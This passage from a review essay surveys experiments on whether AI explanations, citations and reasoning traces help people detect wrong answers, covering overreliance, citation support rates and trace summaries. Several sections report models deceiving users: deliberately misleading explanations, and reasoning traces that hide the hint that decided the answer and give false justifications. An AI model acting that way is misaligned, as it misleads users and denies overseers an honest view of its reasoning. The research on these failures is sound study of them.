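Accuracy did not differ detectably. The right account raised confidence slightly (p = 0.002), and the wrong one raised it nearly as much, though that increase fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Accounts had a larger effect when the researchers corrupted the data to make the forecasts unreliable. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts without an account and only 15% with one, perhaps because the account made the corrupted figures sound sensible. The judges were themselves models, so it is unclear whether people would respond the same way.

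In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a variation on that question, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the rise in confidence may come from considering the question a second time, because the explanation always came second.

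The volunteers' comments suggest why accuracy barely changed. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the new question. For example, GPT-4 had said that free meals go to "eligible" students, and one volunteer used this to work out its view on how many American students are guaranteed lunch at school. In other cases, the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, or a persuasive detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction.

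A model can also produce explanations meant to mislead. Danry and colleagues reported in 2025 that when an AI system mislabelled news headlines as true or false, adding a deceptive explanation shifted people's beliefs further than the wrong label alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. They were less persuasive when their logic was invalid, so people were reading them at least somewhat critically. But a capable model can easily avoid logical errors, and readers who check only the logic will miss a false premise.

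### Explanations that people can check

In most of these experiments, readers could do little with an explanation except judge how convincing it was. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations so often disappoint for this reason, and that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

If a user asks whether 8,051 is a prime number and an assistant replies only "no", the user has to check the answer by trying one possible divisor after another. If the assistant adds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the user can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Fok and Weld use a maze as their example. Finding a route through a large maze may take a long search, but checking a route that someone has drawn only requires following it. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which every known method of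 finding a solution can take exponentially long, while checking a proposed solution is quick.

Such a check may be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the drawn route goes through a wall, the user knows that the explanation is wrong but not whether the maze has a way out. Likewise, if someone claims that 8,051 is 83 × 87, multiplying shows that the claim is false but not whether the number is prime. A partial check can also be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that a route drawn 90% of the way to the exit might save enough effort to help.

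Some explanations don't show whether an answer is correct, however carefully someone reads them. A program might label a film review "positive" and highlight the phrases that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what the program used, but the reviewer could still call the film terrible at the end. By contrast, a reader can confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia.

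This is why Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 is false, but anyone can still use it to check the sum. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations matter for other purposes, such as finding faults in a system or learning over time what it can do.

To test the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five results with checkable explanations, people with AI help did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three it was unclear whether the explanation had contributed, because people also outperformed both when given just the AI's recommendation and a confidence score.

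The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, and some of their classifications are debatable. For instance, they count a model's written reasons for its answers about a long document as uncheckable, but count reasons as checkable in a study of long multiple-choice questions where people could converse with the model. An experiment that sets the difficulty of checking in advance gives stronger evidence.

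### What makes checking worth the effort

Helena Vasconcelos, Jörke and their colleagues at Stanford and the University of Washington had already run such experiments, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain, and often decide that checking is not worth it. They reject the idea that people accept wrong answers because of a fixed bias.

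A simple formula captures the reasoning. Let V be the value of a right answer, p the probability that the AI is right, q the probability that the person ends up right after checking, and c the cost of the check. Accepting the answer unchecked is worth pV on average, and checking it is worth qV − c. Checking therefore pays when

(q − p) × V > c

If an AI gives only its answer, users have to solve the problem themselves to check it. A good explanation reduces that effort. This makes little difference on an easy problem, which takes little effort to solve anyway, but on a hard problem a readable explanation can make checking worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be.

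Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares. Some people saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route always passed through a wall.

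In the small mazes, highlighting the route did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. The researchers expected it to help in the medium mazes, but found no clear effect there either. In the large mazes it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also made people more accurate. The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which contained the same information but took more work to follow. In medium and large mazes, overreliance was higher with written directions than with highlighting, and no lower than with the answer alone.

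In the third study, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, to make mistakes as obvious as possible. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people do not follow an AI when they can see it is wrong. In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent, as the (q − p) × V side of the formula implies. In the fifth, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations for harder mazes.

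These studies are good evidence that the effort of checking an answer is a cause of overreliance, since the researchers varied that effort directly. But mazes are a favourable setting for explanations, because everyone knows that a route can't pass through a wall, and every wrong answer came with a route that did. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such flaw. The failure of the written directions is also a bad sign for chat assistants, whose explanations are mostly prose.

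The formula implies that the more accurate an assistant is, the quicker a check must be to be worthwhile. Suppose a right answer is worth ten minutes of someone's time (V) and a check always reveals the truth, so q is 1. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, a check is worthwhile when it takes less than two minutes. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, the check has to take less than six seconds. People who use a very reliable assistant for everyday questions will have good reason to skip nearly all checks, so its explanations will mostly persuade them rather than help them catch errors. When a mistake could have serious consequences, V is larger and a longer check is worthwhile.

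### Arguments and evidence in fact-checking

Fact-checking resembles what people ask of assistants more than solving mazes does. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to be hard to judge. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had found, and a third saw the claims with ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation based on the same passages. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was right on 78% of the claims.

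| Shown with the claim | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

People were about as accurate overall with the explanation as with the passages, and they took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than with no help. They accepted its verdict in 65% of those cases, and they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject. These readers did not have the passages in front of them to check the quotes against, though quoting evidence makes an explanation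 look checkable.

On these figures, people judge more claims correctly with explanations than with passages once the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If it were right on 95 of 100 claims and people responded in the same way, those with explanations would judge about 84 correctly and those with passages about 78. People with passages would still do better on the five claims the model got wrong.

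Si and colleagues tried two ways to reduce overreliance. One group saw both the passages and the explanation. Another saw a *contrastive* explanation, which set ChatGPT's argument that the claim was true beside its argument that the claim was false. Both methods reduced overreliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone did. Contrastive explanations had an advantage in reducing overreliance because they gave no verdict for people to accept by default.

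A second argument also helps only if readers can tell which one is better. ChatGPT's argument against the Neptune claim was poor. It cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had visited, and treated 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13". A careful reader can reject both points without knowing any astronomy. When both arguments are competent, readers have to rely on what they already know.

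*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in an experiment with GPT-5-mini. It used the questions on which the model was least confident, from subjects that included graduate-level science and detecting deception. People saw the model's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right, but where they were wrong it was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People had mostly learned from the model's correct suggestions and had not become much better at spotting its mistakes.

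In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to reach. Their 208 participants judged eight claims from professional fact-checking sites with help from a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B. For each claim, everyone saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two short documents on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group got no further explanation, a second got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain.

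| Explanation shown | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Almost two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the evidence lay behind links to other websites, and most participants never clicked. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Discrimination was between 37 and 39 points in all three groups, although people who had an explanation opened fewer documents. This suggests that when the evidence is easy to reach, explanations may save people some reading without making them less discerning. The explanations also pointed to specific passages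 in the documents, so people could compare each explanation with its source. One participant reported spotting "errors in the AI's logic" this way.

Because every group could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents themselves reduced overreliance. People may also have been more careful than usual because they were there to evaluate an AI system, had up to five minutes for each claim, and could reject a verdict without supplying their own. Even so, they used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Evidence can also persuade without informing if readers judge it by how it looks. Because the researchers had removed the names of the sources, some people took the mere presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

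### Which tasks benefit

The best predictor of whether an explanation helps people catch errors is how much less effort it takes to check the explanation than to solve the problem. Checking takes far less effort when an assistant finds one clause in a long contract and quotes it beside the original page, or finds the factors of a large number, but only slightly less when it highlights words in a short review.

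A wide gap is not enough if explanations of wrong answers look as sound as explanations of right ones. A reader can see that a wrong route through a maze hits a wall, or that a misquoted clause doesn't match the contract. But a mistaken account of a historical event can be internally consistent, so the reader needs outside evidence to find the fault. The reader also needs enough knowledge to recognise a fault and enough reason to look for one. Friedman's participants missed many plain contradictions, so Fok and Weld's condition, that the explanation allows checking, may be necessary but is not sufficient. The bonus in the maze study shows that people check more when the result matters to them.

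Explanations are most likely to persuade readers without helping them catch errors when the subject is unfamiliar, the text is long and fluent, and its claims rest on evidence the reader can't see. This is also likely when nothing available at the time could settle the question. For example, one of the tasks in Marusich and colleagues' work was to predict whether a student would pass a course. The result depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, so an explanation can make the forecast sound reasonable but can't verify it.

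People also can't always correct the errors they catch. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is. Both people accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise sort the image themselves. On their own, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, so with the AI the first reaches 82% accuracy (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the second 55%. The second person catches every mistake the AI makes but still gets nearly half the images wrong. For someone who can't solve the problem alone, the main benefit of a checkable explanation is knowing when to look for help elsewhere.

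## Citations: trust, clicking and whether the source supports the claim

A citation gives readers who can't check an answer on their own somewhere to look. But many readers take the link as a sign that evidence exists and read on without opening it. The value of citations therefore depends on how seeing one affects readers' trust, how often they open it, and how often the cited page supports the claim.

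### What the sight of a citation does to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), 303 participants each asked a website ten questions of their choice. The website passed the questions to GPT-4 and returned answers of at most three sentences, which participants rated for trust from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a small numeral that showed a web address when the mouse moved over it. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got addresses from a Google search for the answer's own text. The other 87 got addresses picked at random from the results for other participants' questions.

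Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. It was not significantly higher with five citations than with one. Both increases over having no citations are less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual convention. They are also less certain than they look, because each person gave about ten ratings and the analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as independent.

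After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimate that a valid citation added 0.39 points of trust and a random one only about 0.13. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they report no direct test of the 0.13-point increase.

The 0.27-point lower rating for answers with random citations is weak evidence that people notice when a citation is irrelevant. Both kinds of citation looked identical until someone moved the mouse over the numeral, and people did that for only one cited answer in ten. For those answers alone to produce the gap, their ratings would have to be nearly three points lower. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, which is about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the two groups of people.

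Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found a similar effect in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment on a large sample representative of the US population. Links raised trust in AI-generated search answers even when the links were wrong or invented. Highlighting the system's confidence, whether high or low, reduced people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Yet a model's confidence, unlike an invented link, gives some indication of whether the model is right, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

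Neither experiment shows that citations make people accept more wrong answers. Ding's participants wrote their own questions, and the researchers did not score the replies as right or wrong. Kim and colleagues compared right and wrong answers and found that sources alone lowered agreement with wrong ones. Even participants who did not open the links did no worse on wrong answers than people who had no links. Higher trust ratings may therefore not lead to more overreliance, at least among people who know they are being tested.

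### How often people open citations

Ding's participants moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. About a quarter of those who saw one citation per answer did this at least once, compared with 58% of those who saw five. However, the mouse is also more likely to pass over a citation by accident when there are five. The software counted mouse movements, so participants presumably read a source for a smaller share of answers.

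People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or checking may have raised those doubts. Ding and colleagues found no drop in trust over the next few answers after a person found an irrelevant address.

Browsing records give a better idea of what people do outside experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used data that the Pew Research Center collected, with consent, from 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above many search results. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. This difference matters to publishers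 who blame AI summaries for lost traffic.

The 1% is probably an underestimate. Pew counted only the first three sources in each Overview, and it retrieved the Overviews in April, so some people may have clicked on a source that had since disappeared. On a phone, Google might not show any sources until the user tapped "Show more". Even if the true rate were three times as high, people would still not open a cited source in 97% of visits.

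Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, a task that should encourage checking. Even so, hover and click rates stayed below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Most assistants still got satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the assistants, but the number of references may be one reason for the low rates. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer and Claude always gave 10. Checking ten references at half a minute each takes five minutes, which is too long for many questions.

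People can also check an answer without using its links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave links with its answers, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could look anywhere, and a button below the chat opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When participants wanted to check something, they nearly always searched for themselves, and the chatbot's links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened.

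| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Own questions on a research website, 2024 | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ordinary Google searches with an AI Overview, 2025 | Clicking on one of the first three cited sources | About 1% of visits |
| Students judging answers from nine assistants | Hovering over or clicking on a reference | At most about 22% (hover) and 12% (click) |
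| Paid quiz with a chatbot and a search button | Opening any non-AI page | 136 of 199 people, at least once |

Low click rates don't necessarily mean that people are careless, since many searches are about things that hardly matter. Someone who checks only one answer in ten could still catch many errors by choosing the answers most likely to be wrong.

Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether Yazan's participants opened a non-AI page. It depended instead on the person, as 82 people opened such pages for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to open them. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect of people who mostly accept what they read.

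Opening more non-AI pages did not predict more accurate answers either. This is probably partly because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so someone who searched could easily find a page that agreed with the mistake. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but when Yazan and colleagues analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately, the association was significant only for the right ones, so a second AI may have mostly confirmed answers that were already correct.

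### Authority without a link

An answer can also appeal to evidence without linking to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of the answers in this group, 31.9% referred to research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

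The first figure comes from a program that searched for set phrases, and a small manual check suggests that about a third of its matches were wrong. Without those, the figure is about 21%, still 16 times the rate for web addresses. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address (correlation 0.03).

Users may have seen a source more than 1.33% of the time, because an exported conversation preserves the text of an answer but can leave out citations that the product displays in buttons, pop-up previews or a sidebar. The records of ChatGPT and Gemini conversations lack the source fields that Grok and Perplexity records have. Perplexity is a search product built around cited sources, yet web addresses appear in the text of only 0.5% of its recorded answers, because the export keeps sources in separate fields.

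Even those fields are incomplete. Biswas and Lin found no surviving source for 39.8% of the Perplexity answers with citation-like wording. The export may have lost sources that users saw, and there is no way to tell from the record, so the 1.33% is a minimum. The figure for appeals to authority does not have this problem, because those words were in the text that users read.

Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges. They did both more often, relative to accepting the answer, when the answer contained a web address. Links may make people more alert, or people may get more links when they ask about disputed subjects. A reply that seems to accept the answer doesn't show that the user believed it, because the user may have checked it elsewhere before replying.

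### Whether the page supports the claim

Researchers use two measures to score how well an answer's citations support it. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their cited pages support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose an assistant answers a question about Olympic host cities in four sentences:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Pages that support it |
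|---|---|---|
| Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics three times. | List of host cities; history of the Paris Games | Both |
| Tokyo has hosted them twice. | List of host cities; Tokyo travel guide | The list only |
| Tokyo gave up the 1940 Games because of war. | Report on the 1964 Games | None |
| London has hosted them three times. | None | None |

The cited pages support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 60%. If the assistant dropped the travel guide and the report, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 50%. If it cited only the list, and only for the first sentence, precision would also be 100%, but recall would be 25%. It could raise recall by citing many pages for every sentence, but precision would probably fall and the reader would have more to search through.

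Neither measure shows whether the answer is true. All four sentences above are correct, though two lack support. A 2023 list of host cities would fully support the statement that Paris has hosted the Games twice, which is now false.

Liu, Zhang and Liang applied both measures to four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those products are several generations old, but more recent audits still find large gaps.

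Some citation failures are easy to detect. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin mention, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for submitting court decisions that an AI system had invented. Anyone who had looked for those decisions would have found that they did not exist. It takes more work to discover that a real page on the right subject does not contain the claim.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the two problems separately. They gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write research reports with citations, using 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. A program matched each claim to its citation and fetched the page. Another language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the claim. Six of the models illustrate the range among leading developers:

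| Model | Link worked | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. Newer Claude and GPT models have since come out, but they won't necessarily score higher.

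On these figures, a reader learns very little about whether a source supports a claim from a quick look at the cited page. For GPT-5.4, 47.7% of citations support their claims. If the link works and the page is on topic, the probability of support rises only to 47.7/93.7, or 51%, assuming that every supporting page is on topic. For Claude Opus 4.5, it rises from 77% to 80%. Most unsupported claims come with a working link to a relevant page, so the reader has to look for the supporting passage to check a claim.

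Sources supported the claims less often when models could search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of times two models could use their tools, from 2 to 150. Support fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, though the links generally still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that a model combining many pages is more likely to confuse which fact came from which page. If so, long reports may have less reliable citations even though they look better researched.

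Strict marking explains part of the low scores. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain, so a failed claim was not necessarily false. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no citation of their own. If the link was meant to cover only the last sentence, the assistant would lose marks for the rest, although a reader could not tell which sentences it was meant to cover. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions on support.

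Other ways of scoring give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from this benchmark, so the difference probably comes more from the systems and the scoring than from the questions. On a third benchmark, based on questions people had asked Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These results vary too widely for a single percentage to describe how reliable current citations are. In all the audits, though, errors were common enough to matter to anyone who relies on a citation without opening it.

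Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that when GPT-4o with web search answered medical questions, about 30% of its individual statements were not supported by the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. The second figure may matter more to a patient, since one unsupported statement about a dose can do harm even if the rest of the answer is well sourced.

One of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the study, 22 media organisations from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions,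 and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributed largely to poor sourcing.

The 31% includes answers that named no source, so it doesn't measure citation precision. A companion guide from the BBC/EBU lists other failures, including invented links, unverifiable claims about sources, and wrong credit for syndicated stories. Journalists assessed the answers, which is an advantage over using a language model as judge. But they worked for the participating broadcasters, which have an interest in how assistants treat their reporting.

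### When removing citations would help or harm

Citations can raise acceptance of wrong answers among people who leave them closed and lower it among people who open them. A simple model shows which effect is larger. Let o be the share of citations that people open, and r the amount by which an unopened citation raises acceptance of a wrong answer. Let A be the share of wrong answers that people would accept without a citation, and S the share of wrong answers whose cited page appears to support them. Assume that people who open the page accept the answer if the page seems to support it and reject it otherwise. Adding citations then changes the acceptance of wrong answers by

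(1 − o) × r − o × (A − S)

Suppose people would accept 80% of wrong answers without citations (A), an unopened citation adds 5 points (r), and the cited page appears to support a wrong answer 20% of the time (S). Suppose also that people who open a citation accept the answer if the page appears to support it and reject it otherwise. As long as S is smaller than A, citations reduce overreliance when the share of them that people open is greater than r / (r + A − S), which is about 8% here. If people open 10%, acceptance of wrong answers falls by 1.5 points. If they open 1%, as in Pew's data, it rises by more than 4 points, and removing the citations would take away false reassurance.

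The 5 points is the most doubtful number here. Ding and colleagues, and Li and Aral, found that citations raise trust, but Kim and colleagues saw no sign that unopened links made people accept more wrong answers. If r is zero and S is smaller than A, citations can only help with wrong answers, however few people open them. Removing citations because hardly anyone clicks on them would then be a mistake. To settle this, an experiment would need to record both acceptance and clicks in ordinary use.

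The value of S depends partly on how the assistant finds its sources. An assistant can search first and base its answer on the pages it finds, or write the answer first and then look for pages that match, as Ding's website did. The second method is risky when the answer repeats a common misconception, because a search for its wording will tend to find pages with the same mistake. If S rises from 20% to 60% in the example above, citations start to reduce overreliance once people open 20% of them.

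Audits report how often cited pages support claims overall, but they rarely measure what users need to know, which is how much more often pages support true claims than false ones. Poor citations can make careful readers reject right answers. If only half of the citations for right answers support them, a person who rejects every unsupported answer will reject half of the right ones. Treating an unsupported claim as unchecked and searching elsewhere is more sensible, but it takes more time.

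Removing citations would do the most harm where people open them and can use the source to catch an error. A doctor checking a dose against a guideline or a lawyer looking up a judgment has good reason to spend several minutes on one source. Without the link, they would have to find the source themselves or judge the answer by how it sounds. People who never click can also benefit from those who do, because auditors and journalists use citations to find out which assistants misreport their sources.

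The case for removing citations is stronger when an assistant adds them after writing its answer, without checking that they support it, and users seldom open them. Removing them would improve users' calibration if they had been overconfident, but it would not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Removing only the citations that fail an automatic check of support would keep the useful ones, provided the check is accurate.

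Any company that removes links also has to revise the wording around them. Otherwise, phrases such as "studies show" will still reassure users who no longer have the easiest way to check the claim.

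## Showing, summarising or hiding the model's reasoning

Many assistants display some form of reasoning trace while the user waits for an answer. A trace appears to show what happened inside the model, whereas a citation points to evidence outside it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in 2025 with the traces fully visible. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries. What users lose when a company hides the trace depends on what a trace is and how people use it.

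### Why a trace looks like an account of the process

Each token a language model writes depends on all the text before it. A model that has written "3 sprints of 60 metres is 180 metres" can use the 180 when it works out a weekly total, much as a person uses scratch paper. Developers strengthen this use of intermediate steps with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores its final answers, and training makes the kinds of text that led to right answers more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing in it pushes the model to make its written reasoning, or trace, clear, complete or honest. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces that had no meaning for a human reader.

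A model's reasoning text looks familiar to readers because it resembles a student's working in an exam. It is written in the first person, runs in order, contains hesitations such as "wait", and comes before the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell from such text how the model used it. They took traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the missing one. Eighty people with university degrees then chose which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right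 only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task was to pick the earlier sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres. The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because the model wrote something else without it. The test is harsh because the model could still find the 60 metres in the question, so removing one mention of it changed nothing. The result means that people can't work out how the model used its own text just by reading it, even if they understand the arithmetic.

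A display of "thinking" can increase trust even when it contains no reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, by Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), 234 people described a bad habit and a troubling situation to a chatbot. Two of the three groups saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds before the reply. GPT-4o had been prompted to write this text as a statement of values, for example that it aimed to rely on psychological studies. The advice came from the same prompt in every group, and the panel had no influence on it. Ratings of understanding and trust averaged 61.7 out of 100 with no panel and 71.6 with an expert-sounding one. An emotionally supportive panel scored 65.4, not significantly higher than no panel. One participant took the expert panel as confirmation that the chatbot had used reliable sources.

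### Traces that leave out what decided the answer

Real traces can mislead in a similar way. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report on this research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and did not mention the hints.

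Users often hint at the answer they expect. Suppose someone asks a chemistry question and adds that they think the answer is B. The model switches to B because of that remark, but its trace gives only chemical reasons for B. The user would take this as independent support for their view, though the model is mostly repeating it.

How often models acknowledge a hint that swayed them depends a good deal on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 models and found that they did so in 69.7% of cases, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its figure in Anthropic's test. A second scoring method raised the average for the same 12 models to 82.6%.

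Researchers also dispute whether omitting a hint makes a trace unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the traces that failed to mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures. On this view, the trace is incomplete but not fictitious, which fairly corrects the claim that traces are mostly invented. It helps the chemistry student less, because the trace still omits the one remark they needed to know about.

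### What traces and summaries did to users' judgements

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of a bare answer, a reasoning trace and a summary. They recruited people who had finished secondary school, expecting them to be able to follow the explanations but not solve the problems. The maths, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone.

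The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace, which was under 250 words. The fourth group saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it, all written by another DeepSeek model.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
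|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

The paper's main claim is that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. These figures don't support that claim for traces. People who saw the trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided arguments did. Summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points.

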